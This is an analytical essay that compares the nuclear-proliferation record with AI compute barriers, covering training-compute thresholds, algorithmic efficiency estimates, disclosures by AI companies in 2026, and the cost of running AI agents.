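Livermore itself ran a trial, the Nth Country Experiment, that seems to point the other way. In 1964 it asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that a small country could build in small numbers. Robert Selden, another recent graduate, joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The name came from the worry at the time that a fifth nuclear power would follow the fourth, and so on to an unknown *n*th.

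The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the rules. The physicists had security clearances because American law would make anything they produced secret, but they could use only published, unclassified literature. The laboratory gave them computer time and technical support. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away through facial expressions. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three years part-time and ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of the finished design.

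Livermore considered the experiment a success. James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the report, said so to government audiences, and a 1967 State Department notice described the design as workable. According to Dobson, Frank also told him privately that the bomb would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) concluded that there was no evidence of success. Censors had removed nearly all of the technical evaluation. In the fragments that survived, the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers, and its reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. The papers released in 2025 weaken Wellerstein's conclusion because they record the laboratory's verdict, but the grounds for that verdict are still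 secret.

The physicists completed only one step of a weapons programme, since nobody had to make the plutonium or build the device. Their imaginary country already had laboratories and a factory. An appendix to the report described plutonium as the country's major expense, at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them, with several hundred staff. When someone asked Frank whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not, because these ranked in the top quarter of American PhDs. He also said that most technical people would think it much harder to pass on understanding than to steal blueprints.

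This evidence is compatible with the British experience. Three able people could produce a paper design that professionals found credible, but Britain needed about a thousand to turn its knowledge of a working design into a bomb. By the 1960s, explicit knowledge of the basic design was probably not the limiting input for any state with good physicists. Unlike the Los Alamos scientists, Dobson and Selden also knew that a bomb could be built, which no government could keep secret after Hiroshima.

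### Why later projects did worse

Hymans found that nuclear weapons projects have become slower and less likely to succeed, even though the science was public and much of the equipment was for sale. His *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) lists 17 dedicated weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, three succeeded, in Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, after about 17 years on average. Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq and Syria abandoned theirs, and Iran's outcome was still open.

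The averages depend on very few cases. Among the later successes, South Africa took 5 years, about as long as Britain and France, while Pakistan took 18 and North Korea 29. North Korea's figure would be 26 if Hymans had counted its 2006 test, which he regards as a failure. The fall in the success rate is more convincing, and Hymans reports that other published lists of projects show the same trend.

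He finds each of the usual explanations inadequate. Prior experience doesn't account for the pattern, because most of the later states had run research reactors for years before they started, while the first three programmes began when the field was new. Weak political will doesn't fully explain it either. Several French prime ministers tried to shelve the decision to build a bomb, yet France tested one a little over five years after the decision.

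Hymans thinks the difference lies in how leaders treat their scientists. Projects run well when leaders provide ample resources, let the scientists and engineers control their own work, and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders are more likely to do this where institutions are strong and officials follow rules. In what he calls neo-patrimonial states, where power is personal and institutions are weak, leaders can interfere as they like and often wreck their own projects. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the programme in 1987 and put it under suffocating political control. China was also a neo-patrimonial state, but General Nie Rongzhen protected its nuclear scientists from the worst of the interference.

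The reviewers in McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, admired Hymans's book but raised serious objections. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial yet ran the second-fastest project in history. He also thought Hymans had dismissed determination too quickly, since the United States built its bomb during a world war, while Brazil's need for one may have faded as its security improved. Gaurav Kampani questioned the main case study, Iraq. Saddam largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they made little progress. Kampani blamed the chief scientist's authoritarian style and choice of an unproven enrichment technique, as well as Iraq's shortage of skilled workers and industry. He also asked why the same regime had succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons.

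Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies but do not settle the outcome, so an exceptional manager like Nie can overcome them. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any success in a badly governed state can be credited to a good manager. The evidence for his count is stronger than the evidence for his explanation. The states that tried after 1970 were mostly poorer than the earlier ones, and they worked under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter export controls, so several things changed at once. As Fuhrmann says, the case studies may persuade readers that management matters without establishing how much it matters compared with other factors.

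### What the gas centrifuge changed

Many analysts still hold the view that Hymans attacks. He quotes two veterans of the American weapons programme, Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised society could build a bomb in less than three years. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has made a more careful case that applies to poorer countries too. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. He examined 21 centrifuge programmes, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), and rejects the belief that most countries must import the equipment to get the bomb. MIT News reports his finding that today's controls would not have stopped past centrifuge projects.

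The centrifuge replaced gaseous diffusion, the method used in the large American enrichment plants of the 1940s and 1950s. In a diffusion plant, compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing the lighter uranium-235 pass through slightly more easily, but the gain at each barrier is tiny, so the plant needs more than a thousand stages and must compress the gas repeatedly. A centrifuge spins the gas at very high speed, which drives the heavier molecules towards the wall. Each centrifuge stage separates far more than a diffusion stage, and a spinning rotor needs little power to keep turning. A diffusion plant uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each separative work unit, while a modern centrifuge plant uses about 50.

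Enrichment once took nearly three times as much electricity as the industrial city of Detroit, according to Milan's blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), which draws on Kemp's article. Milan writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough material for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Industry also switched to centrifuges, for commercial reasons. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008), Wood, Glaser and Kemp expected centrifuges to replace the last two diffusion plants soon.

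The centrifuge therefore reduced the electricity, floor space and money needed for each unit of separative work, but not the number of units that a bomb requires. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that output per centrifuge at Urenco, a European enrichment company, rose from one unit a year or less to nearly 100 by 2004. A plant producing 5,400 units a year, enough for one weapon from natural uranium, would need thousands of the early machines but only some dozens of the best. The best machines use advanced carbon fibre and are much harder to make, so a state working without help would have to build many simple ones. Its plant would be larger and easier to notice than one with Urenco's equipment.

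Programmes also still needed practical skill. Carrigan describes how Iran, which had all the materials it needed, lost a number of its early centrifuges because they went out of balance and disintegrated. The engineers eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving enough sweat and skin to unbalance the rotors, and fabric gloves solved the problem. Finding the cause probably delayed Iran by some weeks. This supports Kemp as much as his critics, because the engineers lacked knowledge they needed but worked it out for themselves.

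Kemp's claim is about what states could do, not how quickly they would do it. Most of the countries in the study of centrifuge efforts mentioned earlier never produced any material. Most countries had foreign help with a plant, but that doesn't prove they needed it. Kemp is probably right that denying imports can't stop a patient and determined state. It can still delay a poorly organised one, and according to Hymans, many of the states that have tried since 1970 were poorly organised.

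The biggest effect was on detection, because a centrifuge plant draws little power and fits in an ordinary building, leaving satellites and inspectors little to look for. Kemp thinks a secret centrifuge programme would be extremely hard to find. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention that American intelligence followed South Africa's small, covert programme in reasonable detail, but South Africa used a different enrichment process that needed a lot of electricity. Kemp concludes that governments may have to rely less on controlling technology and more on influencing whether states want a bomb.

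### From nuclear inputs to AI inputs

An AI developer needs inputs similar enough to those of a nuclear programme for the comparison to be useful.

| Nuclear programme | AI developer | Similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plant | Computing cluster | Costly, physical, and dependent on parts that few firms make | Developers can rent a cluster from abroad |
| Weapon design | Algorithms | Able newcomers can rediscover much of it from published work | A developer can test its ideas every day |
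| Weaponeers | Research staff | They hold skills that documents don't convey | AI can do part of the work |
| Fissile material | Weights | The plant or cluster exists to produce them | Anyone who has weights can copy them |

Organisation has no separate row because it affects all the others. It would be easy to leave out of a list of AI inputs too, although a badly organised company can presumably waste plenty of chips and good researchers.

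The centrifuge is a good precedent for cheaper or better chips. Both lower the cost of each unit of work and let an actor do the same job in a smaller, less visible facility. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations that a given capability requires, which has no real equivalent in enrichment. Physics fixes the separative work needed to turn a given amount of natural uranium into bomb-grade material with a given amount of waste, but nobody has found a comparable minimum for training a model. If anything, control over physical facilities could weaken as a barrier more quickly in AI than the nuclear case suggests.

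Tacit knowledge should also build up faster in AI than in nuclear weapons programmes. Weapons designers could fully check their judgement only by setting off a nuclear explosion, which is expensive and alerts other countries. AI researchers can train a small model, measure it and try again the same afternoon. But some of the largest training runs are rare and expensive, so the skill of managing them may spread more like the skill of making bombs.

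The mapping fails most seriously for weights. Each bomb uses up its fissile material, so a second bomb needs as much material and enrichment work again. Weights cost almost nothing to copy, and running a model doesn't consume them. Unlike a state that steals fissile material, someone who steals weights can make any number of copies, and the victim still has the original and may not know about the theft. Weights also contain much of the result of their makers' skill, so a thief gets something closer to a finished weapon than to a lump of uranium. Inspectors can weigh a stock of uranium to see whether any is missing, but no equivalent check can establish how many copies of a model exist.

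AI capability also comes in degrees. A state with half the fissile material its design requires has no bomb, but a developer with half the training compute still has a somewhat weaker model, which may be good enough for a particular harmful use. There is no obvious point at which an AI developer has "broken out", and any threshold a regulator sets on a measure such as training compute will have models of nearly equal ability on either side.

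The threshold for dangerous AI capability also moves. The amount of fissile material that was enough for a weapon in 1945 is still enough today, and no defence has made such a weapon harmless. For AI, the compute needed to reach a fixed ability falls each year, while the ability needed to do harm can rise as defenders improve. A model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous once the software's owners have used a similar model to repair them. Analysts could estimate Iran's breakout time because they knew how much material Iran needed and that this amount would not change. To make an equivalent estimate for AI, they would have to specify the capability, the date and the state of the defences, and the estimate could be out of date within a year.

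## Training compute and how fast the need for it falls

For about a decade, the number of operations a developer could use in training was a good guide to how strong a model it could produce. It is a worse guide now because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability. A shortage of training compute therefore delays a developer, and the delay is shorter when methods improve faster.

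### Why compute came to look like the main barrier

Researchers found that models improve predictably as training compute rises. These patterns, called scaling laws, hold for text, speech, protein structures and other kinds of data, and they let developers work out roughly how much a model would improve with more compute. Companies acted on these findings, and Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010.

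Compute was also easy to summarise in one number. When European officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of all training compute, according to an article Epoch AI wrote with policy staff from Google DeepMind. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A developer decides roughly how much compute to use before pretraining starts, whereas a model's abilities can't be tested until the model exists. An auditor can check the compute figure afterwards, and it means much the same thing at every company.

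Governments have used training compute to decide which AI models their rules cover. The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also set a compute threshold, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule from the end of his term, used 10^26 operations to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). Neither US measure remained in force after the change of president, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 to define frontier models. Lawyers and policy researchers meant these thresholds to select models for scrutiny, not to measure danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats them as a trigger for reports and tests, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them only as a first filter,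 with later decisions based on evaluations.

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the usual number format, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations would take 25,000 chips nearly four months and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

### Effective compute and the waiting time

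Counting operations misses the effect of better methods. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the number of operations by algorithmic efficiency, which analysts set at 1 for a base year. If 2027 methods need a sixth as many operations as 2026 methods to reach the same performance, a 2027 training run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 6 × 10^25, with 2026 as the base year.

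The same idea gives a waiting time. Suppose a leading company is the first to reach some capability, using *R* operations, and a smaller developer can afford only *B*. Better methods divide the requirement by *g* every year, so after *t* years it has fallen to *R*/*g*^*t*. The smaller developer can reach the capability once that figure is down to *B*:

*R*/*g*^*t* = *B*, so *g*^*t* = *R*/*B*, and *t* = ln(*R*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

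The table applies the formula to a developer with a hundredth of the compute it needs. The third column adds the effect of cheaper chips for a developer with a constant dollar budget. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so *B* grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. The last column gives the extra delay if the developer loses half its compute.

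| Yearly efficiency gain *g* | Wait for a hundredfold shortfall | The same, with cheaper chips | Extra delay from losing half of *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 3.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | 4.6 months |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 3 months |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.0 years | 2 months |

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of a rival's compute, *B*, each halving of *B* adds the same few months, however much compute the rival had to begin with. Chip export controls that cut a country's training compute to a tenth would delay it by about two years if the compute needed falls threefold each year (*g* = 3), but by only ten months if it falls sixteenfold (*g* = 16).

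Iran's breakout time got shorter only when Iran built centrifuges or accumulated uranium, but an AI developer's wait gets shorter even while the developer does nothing, if others improve the methods and the developer learns of them. A developer that learns of each improvement a year late waits a year longer. The formula also assumes that *g* stays constant and that improvements work equally well at every scale, but some methods may help only in very large runs.

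### Three estimates of the yearly gain

Some of the earliest figures come from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, by 97.7 per cent, a *g* of about 1.7. A later study covering the decade to 2022 found that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months, a *g* of about 2.5.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to pretrain a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, the later stages in which a model practises tasks and learns from feedback, so this figure is best treated as a historical rate.

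Ho's next estimate included those later stages. Comparing models over several years is difficult because new models soon get nearly everything right on an old test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and tests on a single scale, much as Smith and Spaniel did with countries and nuclear indicators. They then described a model's score *C* as

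*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is the training compute, *k* is how much the score rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, a developer can keep the same score while reducing ln(*F*) by Δ*b*/*k*, so *g* = exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The result was about 6.

The weak point is *k*, which Ho's team estimated from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. The value of *g* depends heavily on it. Suppose, for example, that better algorithms add 15 points a year. If ten times the compute would add 20 points, *g* is 10^(15/20), or about 5.6. If it would add only 12 points, *g* is 10^(15/12), or about 18. As a check, the team tried a more direct method and got values from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but considered them unreliable.

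An analysis from December 2025 used the direct method anyway. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each score level, the analyst listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that minimum was falling. Across levels, *g* had a weighted average of about 60 and a median of 16, and ranged from 2 to 30,000.

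The analyst checked the result against two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth as much compute to train as Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, which implies a *g* of at least 40.

The main objection was that a few inefficient models had distorted the average. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for mediocre methods, so almost any model released after them looks like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach its score level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with what was probably much less compute, though algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. When the analyst excluded Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim that these models were responsible for the result.

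Other objections are stronger. Newer models may have had more practice on the kinds of questions the tests contain. Many also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores by using inference compute that the method doesn't count. The method also selects the lowest compute estimate at each level, so a mistakenly low estimate has an outsized effect. The analyst's overall estimate of *g* was about 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200. Both the analyst and the critic thought 3 was too low. The critic's forecast for the following year implied a gain of about 13, and the analyst's a gain of 20.

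The figures disagree partly because they describe different developers. A company at the frontier has no better model to learn from, while a company catching up can train on text written by stronger models, copy methods that others have tested, and skip approaches that others have abandoned. Its *g* should therefore be higher, and the formula should use this higher value because a developer waiting for a requirement to fall is by definition catching up. A *g* between 6 and 20 seems reasonable for a developer that follows the published research and can use other companies' models. For a developer cut off from both, a figure nearer 3 is more plausible.

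### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in late 2026

Outsiders had to guess at the compute behind most leading models until late 2026, when two companies published some of their internal measurements. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that has read "I really like" and assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, averaged over every token in a test text. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of 0.904, which means that it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 per cent. An unreleased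 model from November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, which corresponds to about 48 per cent.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's numbers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

That seven is not a value of *g*, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against release dates, and loss can fall because a developer uses more compute, chooses better data or has better algorithms. Working out an efficiency gain would require the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which Raschka would like to see. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart,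 while OpenAI made its progress in post-training. The company then returned to pretraining, so the sharp bend in 2026 may partly reflect that shift in effort.

OpenAI made this measurement on text from its own codebase and admits that it had little of it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Losses also can't be compared between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the loss. The losses of Anthropic's released models range from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. These are far below OpenAI's, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic's models are better.

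When Anthropic published its training loss curves on 4 December, it also said that most of the models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. It later confirmed that these totals included post-training. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives the fullest account of the reasoning. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if nothing limited the pace of its internal research.

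The company still needs a lot of compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. A run of 10^26 operations at the price assumed above would cost less than 2 per cent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but Kaplan says that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) also need enormous amounts of compute, so counting only the final run underestimates what it takes to develop a model.

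The disclosure gives the least information about the models that matter most. Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who reminded backslashN that "most" does not mean all, guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations. He also guessed that methods discovered since then had made training about three times as efficient, so that repeating Fable 5 would now take about 10^26 operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. He guessed that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, would take 1.5 × 10^27. Nesov is an outsider, and he had previously overestimated the compute for the Claude Opus 4 models. But his guesses show how Kaplan's statement can be true while a developer limited to 10^25 operations is still well short of the frontier.

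The disclosures do show that a very capable model can take much less compute to train than outsiders supposed, which lowers *R* in the formula. If analysts thought a model took 4 × 10^26 operations and it really took 10^26, a developer trying to match it is 15 months closer at *g* = 3, or nine months closer at *g* = 6, than the analysts had calculated.

### Old abilities for small developers, new ones for large

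Pilz and colleagues use a single curve to describe both the access effect and the performance effect of an efficiency gain. They start from their formula for performance and add that an investment *i* buys *b* = *f_h*(*i*) operations, where *f_h* depends on the hardware. Performance then becomes a function of investment, *p* = *f_c*(*i*). This curve rises as chips and algorithms improve. The access effect is the resulting fall in the investment needed to reach a given performance, and the performance effect is the increase in performance for a given investment.

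The table follows three developers who each spend a constant number of operations on their largest run, with *g* = 6. The entries are effective compute in year-0 terms. The example assumes that some dangerous capability requires effective compute of 10^26.

| Year | Small group, 10^24 operations | Mid-sized firm, 10^25 operations | Leader, 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^25 | **10^26** |
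| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | **3.6 × 10^26** | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | **2.2 × 10^26** | 2.2 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

The bold entries mark the first year in which each developer has passed the threshold. The leader has a hundred times the small group's effective compute in every row, and the gap would widen if the leader's budget grew. People who are relaxed about falling costs often point out, correctly, that the followers never catch up.

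The leader's progress doesn't matter, however, for a dangerous capability with a fixed threshold. A model that can help somebody make a pathogen is dangerous even if a better model exists elsewhere. The small group reaches the threshold after 2.6 years whatever the leader is doing by then, because the time depends only on the compute the capability first needed, the group's own compute and the rate of improvement.

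The lead matters in direct contests. Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples, where the stronger model can take most of the reward even if its advantage is small, and the same may be true of some kinds of cyber conflict. The lead matters much less where a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress has hardly mattered. Some harmful tasks probably have a ceiling too. On these tasks, once a model gives instructions that work, a better model adds little, and everyone who reaches that level is equally dangerous.

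A better defence of the relaxed view is that leaders can use their head start to raise the threshold, for example by helping software owners to repair flaws. If repairs double the effective compute an attacker needs each year, a requirement that would have fallen sixfold a year falls only threefold, and the small group's wait grows from 2.6 years to 4.2. If repairs raise the requirement sixfold a year, it stops falling and the group never meets it.

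Nobody has measured how fast defences raise such a requirement, and the answer surely differs between dangers. Software owners can install a repair within days, although many don't. Pilz and colleagues suspect that biology may favour the attacker so strongly that even a much better model would not help the defender enough. Where that is so, the wait only provides time to prepare, and it is useful only if the leader notices the capability when it first appears. The leader may not notice, because abilities can emerge abruptly even though performance improves smoothly, and developers often don't know in advance what a given amount of effective compute will bring. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would reach that loss within about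 four months of November 2026.

### Legal thresholds while the requirement falls

A law that sets a fixed threshold for training operations may cover more models each year and still miss dangerous ones. More models exceed the threshold as spending grows. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Meanwhile, developers can do more each year without crossing a threshold. At *g* = 6, a run just under 10^26 operations has over 200 times as much effective compute as a run of the same size three years earlier.

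Lowering the threshold helps for a while. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for regulators to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. A tenfold cut makes up for 15 months of progress at *g* = 6 and ten months at *g* = 16, so legislators would have to repeat it every year or so. Repeated cuts would eventually extend the rules to many companies and universities whose models are harmless.

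Total training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably began as GPT-4o and was then trained further in reasoning. The extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but the share of graduate-level science questions answered correctly rose from 48 to 77 per cent. Part of this gain came from letting the model think for longer when it answers. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference, yet a law that adds up operations counts both uses equally.

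The total also depends on what regulators include. Microsoft's phi-4 learned partly from text that a stronger model had written, and producing that text took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining budget. The AI Act counts this kind of compute, but Executive Order 14110 did not. Operations also vary in size, because chips can calculate with shorter, less precise numbers. A typical chip performs about twice as many operations a second when the numbers are half as long.

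Even within a single company, the compute used for training no longer rises with every model generation. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to another Epoch AI article, because OpenAI was short of time and could scale up post-training faster on a smaller model. A rule based on training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 as riskier.

Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on loss, which would capture better algorithms as well as more compute. Kaplan replied that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. He notes that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped the weaker model and let the stronger one through. He also warns that developers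 could make their losses look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss.

This criticism is fair, but it applies more strongly to compute, which doesn't account for algorithms or the value of post-training. Compute thresholds are still worthwhile as a first filter alongside tests of ability, because a regulator can apply them before a model exists and the largest training runs will probably still produce many of the most capable models. A fixed threshold used alone will miss more of the capable models each year.

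### Who still lacks training compute

The remaining protection depends on the size of the developer. The table assumes a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and uses the same chip performance and price as before.

| Largest run the developer can afford | Hardware needed | Approximate cost | Wait at *g* = 3 | Wait at *g* = 6 | Wait at *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
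| 10^25 operations | 10,000 chips for a month | $14 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 10 months |
| 10^24 operations | 1,000 chips for a month | $1.4 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^22 operations | 8 chips for five weeks | $14,000 | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 3.3 years |

If the capability first needed 3 × 10^26 operations, as Nesov guesses for Fable 5, every wait would be a year longer at *g* = 3 and about five months longer at *g* = 16.

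For a government or a well-funded company, training compute is now a weak barrier to matching an existing capability. Either can probably afford far more than 10^25 operations, and if it can't, it has to wait about a year for the requirement to fall. Smaller training runs are also easier to hide.

A criminal group or lone individual with eight chips would have to wait several years before they could train a dangerous model, even on optimistic assumptions, and those assumptions become less reliable the further they are extended. A *g* of 16 sustained for more than three years would mean a ten-thousandfold cut in the compute required, and nobody knows whether a model trained with so little could hold the knowledge that the capability depends on. For now, training compute still stops these people from building a dangerous model themselves, but not from using one that somebody else has trained.

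Compute is still scarce at the frontier in the sense that leaders evidently believe more of it would help, since they spend several times more on it each year. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that extra compute is more useful for experiments than for longer final runs. If leaders keep their largest runs near 10^26 operations while everyone else's budgets grow, the shortfall *R*/*B* shrinks from both sides, and the time between a leader's first dangerous model and the next developer's could fall to months.

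## Inference compute and the cost of using a model

Using a model that somebody else has trained avoids the cost of training, but every answer still takes time on a chip, and running more copies at once takes more chips. Two groups with the same weights can therefore have very different capabilities if one can afford to run a few copies for an afternoon and the other can run a million all year.

### From chips to tokens

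A model handles each request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole request at once, and the chips' arithmetic speed limits how fast this goes. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips must again fetch from memory the weights and stored data about the conversation so far, so memory speed is the limit.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the numbers for Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model on its index at the time, running on racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The weights take up about 500 gigabytes, but the chips can fetch them once and use them for many users together. In an idealised version of the calculation, the time a rack needs to read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000 for each of *B* users is

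time = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

Serving one user takes 0.87 seconds, and serving 869 users together takes 1.3 seconds. A company with thousands of customers therefore pays far less per answer than an individual who runs a private copy. The individual needs about three such chips just to hold the weights, though not a whole rack. Real racks are slower than the formula implies. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs, the chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of rated memory speed.

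Chips write far fewer tokens a second when the model must keep more text in view. Epoch AI estimated that the world's Blackwell chips could write 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000. Agents typically make long requests because they work through a task in many steps and keep rereading their files and earlier results. The table divides these totals by the number of chips and by 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed Epoch AI sets for each user. The last column assumes that renting a chip costs $4 an hour.

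| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Agents one chip can keep running | Chip cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 165 | 2 cents |
| 25,000 | 50 | 8 cents |
| 128,000 | 4 | 97 cents |

### From tokens to agents and finished tasks

Most users buy tokens from a provider instead of renting chips. The number of agents that a budget keeps running is then

*N* = *B* / (*p* × *r*)

where *B* is now the budget per hour, *p* is the price of an output token (including the input that goes with it), and *r* is the number of tokens an agent writes per hour. An agent writing 35 tokens a second writes 126,000 an hour. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. An agent therefore costs about $7.60 an hour with Opus and $1.50 with Kimi, and a budget of $1,000 an hour keeps about 130 Opus agents or 660 Kimi agents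 running.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for the whole world. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part in shortest supply, to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, the result is 33 to 171 million agents using the most capable models. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Because agents can work continuously, Li and Bye equate the first range to the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees.

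Hours are not finished work, though. Li and Bye count one continuously running session as one agent, whatever it achieves. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and the six included the two that lead its capabilities index. The last step from chips to results is therefore a success rate:

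cost per finished task = *p* × *r* × *d* / *s*

where *d* is the length of an attempt in hours and *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. If an Opus agent works for ten hours and succeeds one time in five, a finished task costs about $380. Somebody also has to work out which attempt succeeded, and in open-ended work that may cost more than the tokens.

### Buying better results from the same model

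Users can also spend money to get more from a fixed model, either by letting it reason for longer, as in the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o, or by running a task many times and keeping the attempt that works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300. At $100 an attempt, spending $30,000 would raise the chance of success from 1 to 95 per cent.

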